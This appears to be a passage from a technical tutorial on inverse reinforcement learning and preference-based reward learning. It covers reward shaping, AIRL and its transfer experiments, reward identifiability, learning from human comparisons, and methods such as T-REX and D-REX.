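They proved that $\hat r$ has the same optimal policies as $r$. Along a trajectory, the potential of each state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

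$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task goes on indefinitely, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. They also proved that no other kind of addition to a reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics.

Programmers use shaping to speed up learning. For example, a robot with a shaped reward might gain a point for each step towards the door and lose one for each step away. The potential is then minus the distance to the door. Shaping is a problem for IRL because demonstrations from a single environment generally fit the shaped reward as well as the original.

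Suppose an agent makes a single choice. In training, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 leads to a dead end, and then the episode ends. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, without discounting. We use each state's value as the potential, which is 1 at the start and at the goal, and 0 at the dead end and after the episode. The shaped reward is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for action 1, 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for action 2, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the goal. An IRL method that learns a reward on actions may therefore score action 1 at 0, action 2 at −1 and everything else at 0, which fits the demonstrations perfectly.

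Now the environment changes, and the two actions swap their outcomes.

| Choice | Leads to in training | Leads to after the swap | Total after the swap, reward on actions | Total after the swap, reward on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Goal | Dead end | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | Dead end | Goal | −1 | 1 |

The reward on actions leads the agent to the dead end, while the reward on states still leads it to the goal. In Fu and colleagues' version, the agent returns to the start after each choice and receives a penalty for every wrong one, so the loss after the swap grows without limit.

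### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner's own action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ are known, so training the discriminator only adjusts $f$. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a \mid s)$. So $f = \log \pi_E$, which keeps the information that GAIL loses. For the expert who goes left 80% of the time, $f$ ends at $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for left and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for right. The difference of 1.39 is the same as in maximum-entropy IRL.

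The policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. The $-\log \pi$ term is larger for unlikely actions, so it keeps the policy from becoming deterministic.

This simple version imitates well, but its reward is tied to the training environment. For a maximum-entropy expert, $\log \pi_E$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, known as the advantage of the action. The advantage is a shaped version of the true reward with the state's value as the potential, as in the example of the swapped actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ in two:

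$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the reward that a new learner will reuse, and depends only on the state. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and the new learner doesn't need it. In the example, $f$ must be 0 for moving to the goal and −1 for moving to the dead end. Setting $g$ to 0 at the start and $h$ to the value of each state gives these numbers.

Two theorems support restricting the reward to states. The first applies when the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and the learned reward produces the right policy in training. The two rewards then differ by a constant, and the learned one works under any dynamics. The theorem also requires a chain of links between every pair of states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

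The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same policy differ by shaping. Since neither reward depends on the action, the shaping term can't either, so all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. The links between states imply that every state in the environment has this same potential, so shaping changes every reward by the same amount.

The condition matters, for example, for a robot on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square at each step, and so alternates between black and white. Adding a bonus of 1 on white squares and a penalty of 1 on black ones changes the total reward by the same amount for every route of the same length from the same start, so it is impossible to tell from demonstrations whether the demonstrator preferred white. If the learned reward includes this bonus, a later robot that can stand still may stop on a white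 square. Allowing the robot to stand still during training removes the ambiguity because it links the two colours: the robot can then reach either colour from the same square.

The second theorem, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone, is too strong if read literally. By the 1999 theorem, a shaping term written as a function of the current and next states does not change the optimal policy under any dynamics. The second theorem's conclusion does hold for rewards on states and actions, which is the kind used in its proof's counterexample.

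### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the researchers changed the dynamics. When the learned reward depended on both the state and the action, a policy trained on it was only slightly better than random after the change.

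They then took two simulated physics tasks, froze the reward learned in each, and used it to train a new policy in a changed environment. In the first task, a point had to get past a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left in training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a reward based on state alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

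In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. AIRL with a state reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in any demonstration. A policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards.

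The comparison with GAIL is uneven because AIRL's ant trained with its damaged body and GAIL's did not. Rewards that depended on actions are a better comparison because the ant also trained with its damaged body under those rewards, and they failed too. An adversarial version of guided cost learning also failed, but it had done badly on all but the simplest task even when the environment stayed the same.

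When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Given 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a reward on states and actions scored 1,239 on the unmodified ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,359 and 1,643 for GAIL. With a reward on states alone, AIRL's HalfCheetah score fell to 892, so restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse, even though it helps the reward transfer to a changed environment.

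A reward learned alongside a policy tends to explain behaviour only near that policy, which is why guided cost learning's pouring reward often failed to train a new policy. AIRL reduces this problem by training its discriminator on samples from the last 20 rounds. In the physics tasks, $g$ was a linear function of the state, and only $h$ was a neural network. A linear reward has little capacity to memorise a route, so the tests don't show how well a more flexible reward would transfer.

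### When actions have a cost of their own

A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalize an action itself. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards for walking usually include a penalty for large forces. When they repeated Fu and colleagues' two transfer tests, the damaged ant moved aggressively under AIRL's state reward and sometimes flipped over.

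Their alternative, EAIRL, learns a reward on states and actions but replaces the freely learned $h$ with empowerment, a measure that is higher in states where the agent has more influence over what happens next. Empowerment also guides the policy during training, which is meant to keep the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations. The table gives average scores over five runs in the changed environments.

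| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.0 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −19.3 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL, states and actions | −7.0 | 348.4 |

AIRL's state reward achieved about 41% of the true reward's score on the ant, the same as in the original experiment. EAIRL did much better on the ant but only slightly better in the maze. This supports the criticism, but EAIRL also trains the policy differently, so the action-dependent reward may not explain the whole gain.

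Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, defend rewards that depend only on the state because the value of an action depends on what it leads to. A learner in a different environment may need other actions to reach the same goal and should not copy the old ones. This argument holds for actions that are only a means to an end. But effort, wear and energy use are undesirable in any environment, and a state reward can account for them only if the state includes them.

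### What one environment can reveal

Fu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by assuming a simple kind of reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) instead asked, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which environments allow an observer with unlimited demonstrations to recover a reward on states and actions. They assumed that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, and that every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. Under these assumptions, and with long enough episodes, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the environment's loops share no common factor above 1.

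On the chessboard, every loop has an even length, so the reward is not identifiable. Adding a single place where the agent can stand still creates a loop of length 1 and makes the reward identifiable. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design a maze where the mouse can stay put. Their test for whether an environment makes the reward identifiable takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

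The observer can now recover the reward's dependence on actions from a single environment because the episodes have a fixed length, which the observer knows. At the last step, the demonstrator has no future to plan for, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. This is consistent with the shaping theorem, because with a fixed length the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer disappears from the sum for the shaped reward, so shaping changes behaviour near the deadline. Demonstrations of a task without a deadline don't provide this information.

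Random outcomes make the reward harder to identify. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The demonstrator cannot influence whether it reaches that state, so it acts at random, just as it would under a constant reward. Even unlimited demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards, but only the non-constant one would be useful in an environment where actions had an effect.

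The example also shows that Fu and colleagues' first theorem does not hold for all random environments. Any state can follow any other, so the theorem's condition on links is satisfied, yet the reward is not identifiable. The proof concludes that the possible next states share the same potential, which is correct when each action has a single result. When results are random, only the average potential has to be the same for every action, as it always is in this example.

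AIRL's split discriminator has a related difficulty when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state of value 2 or one of value 0. An expert and a learner who take this action have the same chance of reaching each state, so the outcome doesn't help distinguish them. But if $h$ equals the state's value and there is no discounting, the formula $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ gives the two outcomes scores that differ by 2. Fu and colleagues treat each score as a noisy estimate of the advantage that is correct on average, but their proof that AIRL recovers the true reward covers only environments without randomness.

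### What several environments add

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. In the swapped-actions example, a demonstrator who wants to reach the goal chooses action 1 before the swap and action 2 after it. A fixed preference for action 1 explains only the first choice, while a reward at the goal explains both.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extended Cao and colleagues' result on sufficiently different environments to a finite number of demonstrations. The learned reward transfers to any dynamics when there are experts in at least two sufficiently different environments, but with only one expert, the guarantee is limited to small changes in the dynamics.

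Demonstrations take skilled people's time, so the next problem is choosing which environments to collect them in. A laboratory can often change an object's weight or friction easily and then ask for another demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

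They proved that the resulting loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that after the first phase this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. An environment outside the available set may have an additional loss that no number of demonstrations can remove. This loss comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but have no effect on behaviour in any of the available ones.

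Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments. The table shows each method's loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. Lower is better. In the "uniform" sets, the environments all differed from each other by a similar amount, while in the "mixed" sets some were alike and others very different.

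| Method | Environments demonstrated | Loss, uniform sets | Loss, mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with chosen environments, no first phase | Several | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL with environments in turn | Several | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, one policy for all environments | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Policies trained on a reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy, even though the researchers trained a new one for every test environment. In the uniform sets, RIME also did well without learning a reward, so most of the improvement there came from having demonstrations in several environments. Choosing the environments made a larger difference in the mixed sets. GAIL did worst in both, as expected, because its discriminator was not designed to be a lasting reward.

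In a second test with 100 random mazes, the method without a first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as IRL with 100 demonstrations collected in turn. The method often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. The demonstrator wanders at random there, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

These environments are small enough to solve exactly. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator is. Villin and colleagues did not test neural-network rewards or physical robots.

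### When the demonstrator's environment was already different

So far, the learner has trained in the demonstrator's environment and moved afterwards. A car may instead learn from recordings of another car with different brakes. Viano and colleagues studied this case for maximum causal entropy IRL with a reward on states. They compared a learner whose demonstrations come from a different environment with one whose demonstrations come from its own, and proved that the difference in return is at most

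$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The distance $d$ between the learner's dynamics $T^L$ and the expert's dynamics $T^E$ is the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. If one action's outcome changes in 1% of cases and nothing else changes more, $d$ is 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the possible loss is 1.8 out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives 198, which exceeds the maximum return of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers also constructed a case that reaches the bound, so no general formula of this form can be tighter.

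The learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, but in its own environment this may be impossible or a poor way to earn the true reward. To address this, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent. The learner's normal dynamics get weight $\alpha$, and the opponent chooses the dynamics that get the remaining weight to do as much harm as possible. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the policy is trained to handle any dynamics within a distance of 0.2 of the learner's own. In their experiments, this version performed more stably than standard IRL when the two environments differed. The method still requires a guess at the size of the mismatch, because the expert's dynamics are unknown.

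### Rewards written as code

It is hard to tell whether a neural-network reward has captured the goal or the demonstrated route. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. The language model generates several programs from some of the demonstrations, and GRACE scores them by how well they separate the expert's states from other states. GRACE then prompts the language model to correct a program, using states that the program scored wrongly. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process, typically for 100 generations.

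On BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded every time at going to a red ball among other objects, compared with 35% of the time for GAIL. On a new task, opening the door that matches a key, the success rate was 35% with GRACE, 20% with GAIL and 79% with the true reward.

The programs make some mistakes easy to find. For a task that required opening two doors in order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In its program for the one-legged Hopper, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of the first two state variables, because those values are typical of expert states. But the code adds the negative values themselves, which lowers the reward. Even the intended rule was only a pattern in the recordings, and it might not hold for a body of a different shape.

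Sapora and colleagues adopted AIRL's training objective to make the rewards transferable, but their discriminator uses the state reward alone, without the shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Fu and colleagues' proof relies on that term, so it does not cover GRACE. The programs scored held-out BabyAI trajectories correctly, which is evidence that they work in new room layouts, but the experiments did not change what actions do. Sapora and colleagues warn that a small change in the environment could break an assumption in the code and make the reward fail completely, whereas neural networks often get worse more gradually.

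### Safety barriers and unseen obstacles

Another way to make a discriminator describe something more lasting than the route is to build a safety rule into it. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, borrow the rule from control theory. A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a safe controller limits how fast it may fall:

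$$h(s') - h(s) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(s).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a robot at a barrier value of 1 must not drop below 0.8 in one step, and a robot at 0.1 must not drop below 0.08. A robot therefore has to slow its approach as it gets closer to danger.

The discriminator's score for a transition is the margin by which it satisfies the rule, $h(s') - h(s) + \alpha h(s)$. This resembles AIRL's formula, with $\alpha h(s)$ as the state reward and $h(s') - h(s)$ as an undiscounted shaping term, except that both terms come from $h$. Nobody has to label unsafe states, because the method treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's as unsafe. This assumption is crude, since the learner spends more time in safe states as it improves. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can become too cautious if the demonstrations cover only a few of the safe ways to do the task.

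A simulated car learned to reach a goal while the positions of horizontal walls varied, and was then tested with an added vertical wall that was absent from training. Without the barrier, GAIL collided in 20.5% of runs on average, with large differences between training runs, and MPAIL, an adversarial method that plans ahead with a model of the robot, collided in 12.3%. Adding the barrier eliminated collisions for both. AIRL had no collisions even without the barrier, so this test gives no evidence that the barrier makes AIRL safer. MPAIL without the barrier earned the highest task reward, despite its collisions.

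The researchers then transferred policies and planners from simulation to a real robot without further training and ran each method 20 times over four new obstacle arrangements.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier helped the planner avoid obstacles and reach the goal. With GAIL, it prevented collisions, but the robot almost never reached the goal. Even with no collisions in twenty runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Control theory guarantees safety only if the barrier function satisfies the rule in every relevant state, and training a network to separate expert from learner does not prove that it does so. Training had varied the obstacles' positions, which gave the robot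 some preparation for new arrangements but none for the differences between the simulator and the real world.

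## How does learning a reward from human preferences differ?

The safety barrier and GAIL's discriminator both learn from labels that record who visited a state, not how good the state was. In preference learning, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a reward network learns to predict such choices. The loss function is almost the same as a discriminator's, but the learned reward does not fade as the learner improves.

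### The Bradley–Terry model

People sometimes pick the worse of two options, especially when the two are close. A model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 accounts for this by giving each option a score. In preference learning the score is the return $G$, and the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp G(\tau_1)}{\exp G(\tau_1) + \exp G(\tau_2)} = \sigma\big(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

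Suppose the living-room robot takes one route with a return of 3 and another with a return of 1. The difference is 2, so a person prefers the first route with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. With returns of 1.5 and 1, the probability is 0.62. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To learn a reward from such choices, a network assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and the sum is the clip's predicted return $G_\theta$. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

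$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(G_\theta(\tau_w) - G_\theta(\tau_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred clip and $\tau_l$ the rejected one. If the predicted returns are 3 and 1 and the person chose the first clip, the loss is 0.13 and the network hardly changes. If the person chose the second, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the predicted returns is about seven times as strong. Nobody has to state how much better a clip is or which moment made it better. The network has to divide the credit among the steps, which takes many comparisons.

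### Training from short video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to neural-network policies. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning improves it using the reward network's predictions.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or declares the two impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
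3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the comparisons so far.

The next clips show the improved policy's behaviour. The researchers trained several reward networks on different samples of the labels and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
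|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to reinforcement learning on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, with large differences between them |
| Backflips with the one-legged Hopper | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| HalfCheetah moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
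| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of each episode |

Contractors supplied most of the labels for the standard tasks. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per label. The researchers supplied the labels for the last three rows. In 2017, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computation for one Atari game cost about $25.

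Human labels were usually slightly less useful than labels from a program that knew the true reward, but there were exceptions in both directions. In Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. The resulting policy did better than one trained on the true score with the same reinforcement-learning method, because random play rarely overtakes anything. In Qbert, the policy failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. These results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

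Christiano and colleagues also kept episodes from ending early, because early endings alone can train a robot not to fall, as in the Hopper experiment with an uninformative discriminator. This makes the 700-label result more convincing.

The backflip shows most clearly why comparisons are useful. No person can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot's joints, and a reward formula for one is hard to write, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer.

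### Two logistic losses

As before, let $z(x)$ be the discriminator's output before conversion to a probability, so that $D = \sigma(z)$. The discriminator minimises

$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(z(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{learner}}\big[\log \sigma(-z(x))\big].$$

The discriminator loss and $L_{\text{pref}}$ are both logistic losses, but the first scores samples one at a time and the second scores them in pairs. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, consider the case where every pair consists of one expert sample and one sample from another policy, with the expert's always marked as preferred. The best possible score then ranks samples by how much more often the expert produces them than the other policy does, which is the same ranking an ideal discriminator gives. Switching to the pairwise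 loss therefore gains nothing if the labels still record only where each sample came from.

In the earlier one-state example, the expert goes left 80% of the time. Suppose a person comparing the two directions also picks left in 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 4 = 1.39$.

| Learner goes left | Score of left minus right, ideal discriminator | Reward of left minus right, human comparisons |
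|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 1.39 |

Unlike the discriminator's score, the preference reward stays higher for going left, so a learner that maximises it without an entropy term ends up going left every time. If left really is better, this learner outperforms the expert.

A discriminator can also be good at telling demonstrations from a model's answers but poor at measuring quality. In a language-model experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, discriminators scored a demonstration above a model's answer 83% of the time for one audience and 91% for another. But the highest-scoring of 16 model answers beat a random choice in only 58% of the comparisons with a clear winner, perhaps partly because the 16 answers were so similar.

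### What one demonstration or one comparison reveals

Maximum-entropy IRL treats a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done. Restricting the choice to two options gives the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. In the earlier example of three routes with returns of 3, 1 and 1, the demonstrator takes the first with probability 0.79 and each of the others with probability 0.11. If only the first two routes existed, the probability of the first would be 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.11) = 0.88, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the comparison model from IRL in this way.

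A demonstration is therefore treated as preferred to every alternative, while a comparison between two options provides roughly one bit of information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that comparisons provide a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the demonstration as better than the alternatives, which makes the demonstrator the standard of success. With maximum-entropy IRL, a learner can do somewhat better than the demonstrator by avoiding random slips, but it can't avoid the demonstrator's systematic mistakes. Learning from human comparisons doesn't require a good example. Even if two clips both show a robot falling over, a person who picks the less clumsy fall provides some evidence that staying upright is better.

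### Ranking the demonstrations

Comparisons can also allow a learner to outperform its demonstrators. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked a set of mediocre demonstrations from worst to best and fitted a reward to the ranking. Their method, T-REX, minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on thousands of short segments cut from the demonstrations, treating the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as preferred. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good segment, but there are enough pairs to train a neural network from about a dozen demonstrations. Fitting the reward requires no practice in the environment, so T-REX avoids the inner loop of classical IRL and uses reinforcement learning only after the reward is finished.

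A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any unranked demonstrations. If one demonstration ranks above another, their returns must differ.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations per game, recorded from partly trained policies and ranked by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with GAIL and with behavioural cloning from observation, which infers the actions missing from the demonstrations.

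| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. GAIL's scores are so low that it failed to imitate at all, so they are not evidence that imitation cannot surpass the demonstrator. The simulated robots are a better test. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX travelled significantly further than the best demonstration, while cloning and GAIL usually failed to beat even the average one.

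The Qbert score is the most impressive but the least informative. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly for games that scored higher than the demonstrations, and the policy earned its points with a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Hero, the reward extrapolated badly and the policy scored zero.

T-REX does not need a perfect ranking. When paid workers compared the Atari recordings, the majority choice matched the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On the robot tasks, ranking demonstrations by when in training they were recorded worked about as well as ranking them by score for most sets of demonstrations. This suggests that a learner could infer a goal by watching a beginner improve.

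A second method, D-REX, removes the need for a human to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a policy by behavioural cloning, then run it with increasing random noise in its actions. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, ranks the trajectories accordingly and passes them to T-REX. Features that become rarer as the noise increases are probably desirable, while those that don't change probably don't matter. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX significantly outperformed both standard imitation methods and the demonstrator, with no human input beyond the demonstrations.

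Brown and colleagues also proved when a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, it is enough that

$$G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{demo}} \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator's average return falls short of the best possible, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learner's policy and the best one. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor and the learned reward is accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2. For rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the learner is guaranteed to outperform a demonstrator who averages 97 if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 1. With a reward error of 0.1, the last term is 20, and the guarantee covers only demonstrators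 who average below 80.

According to another result in the D-REX paper, seven random comparisons would be enough to eliminate 99% of the possible reward weights. But each comparison would have to be a random test of the true reward, which nobody can arrange, so D-REX uses noisy trajectories as a heuristic substitute. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions this substitute because noise may not steadily worsen behaviour in more complex tasks. For example, if the cloned policy is stuck in a corner, a few random actions may free it.

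### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much each kind of data can reveal about the reward. For each kind, they identified every change to the reward that would leave the data the same, no matter how much was collected.

One such change is shaping. Another is possible when outcomes are random and the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose rolling forward on wet tiles takes the robot onto the rug or into the wall with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward for reaching the rug and subtracting 5 from the reward for hitting the wall leaves the action's average reward unchanged. A demonstrator who plans by average reward will behave as before, so demonstrations cannot reveal the change, although a comparison between a clip that ends on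 the rug and one that ends at the wall can.

| Unlimited data from one environment | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Demonstrations from a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
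| Error-free comparisons of clips | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips | None |

No type of data can be used to learn the reward for transitions that cannot happen in the environment. Data on complete trajectories also leave unknown the reward for possible transitions that no run can reach from its starting state.

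Comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them, because the error rate indicates how much two returns differ. If people choose a return of 3 over a return of 1 in 88% of cases and a return of 2 over 1 in 73%, we can infer that the first difference is larger. A judge who never errs picks the higher return every time in both cases. In the earlier example, the gamble pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while the safe action pays 1. From this judge's choices, we would learn only that 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 0. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 30, but the gamble would then average 3 instead of 0.3, making it better than the safe action.

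This ambiguity is often harmless. Among the sources in the table, only error-free comparisons may lack information needed to find the best policy in the same environment. The ambiguity matters when the dynamics change. If the tiles dry out and the robot always reaches the rug, a reward learned from demonstrations could be wrong by 5 or any other amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any source that permits this kind of redistribution, the average learned reward of an action can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed.

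The last row of the table describes an ideal case that does not occur in practice. It requires people to compare clips of every length, including a single step against an empty clip, and their errors to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length within each task, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step would not change any comparison. The experiments with absorbing states showed that this constant can determine whether a learner tries to survive or to end the episode early.

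### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

In theory, unlimited comparisons of clips would make demonstrations unnecessary, but with only a few thousand comparisons, demonstrations help a lot, mainly because they lead the learner to behaviour worth comparing.

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with preferences on nine Atari games. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert player's recordings. They then learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of the policy's play, and used it to improve the policy. In most runs, a program with access to the true score replaced the human judge. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro the agent outperformed the human expert.

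In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play almost never finds anything useful, agents trained from human comparisons alone made no progress. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. However, demonstrations lowered performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly.

Ibarz and colleagues also converted demonstrations into comparisons. They paired clips of the early policy with randomly chosen clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. They describe this as closely related to GAIL, and the labels record only whether each clip came from the policy or the expert. The extra labels helped in three games that are hard to explore. They hurt performance in Breakout because the expert never used the strongest tactic, tunneling through the bricks and bouncing the ball behind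 the wall.

Zeng and colleagues describe a more recent method for language models, called AIHF, that fits a single reward to both kinds of data. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it maximises

$$w_{\text{demo}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big] + w_{\text{pref}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

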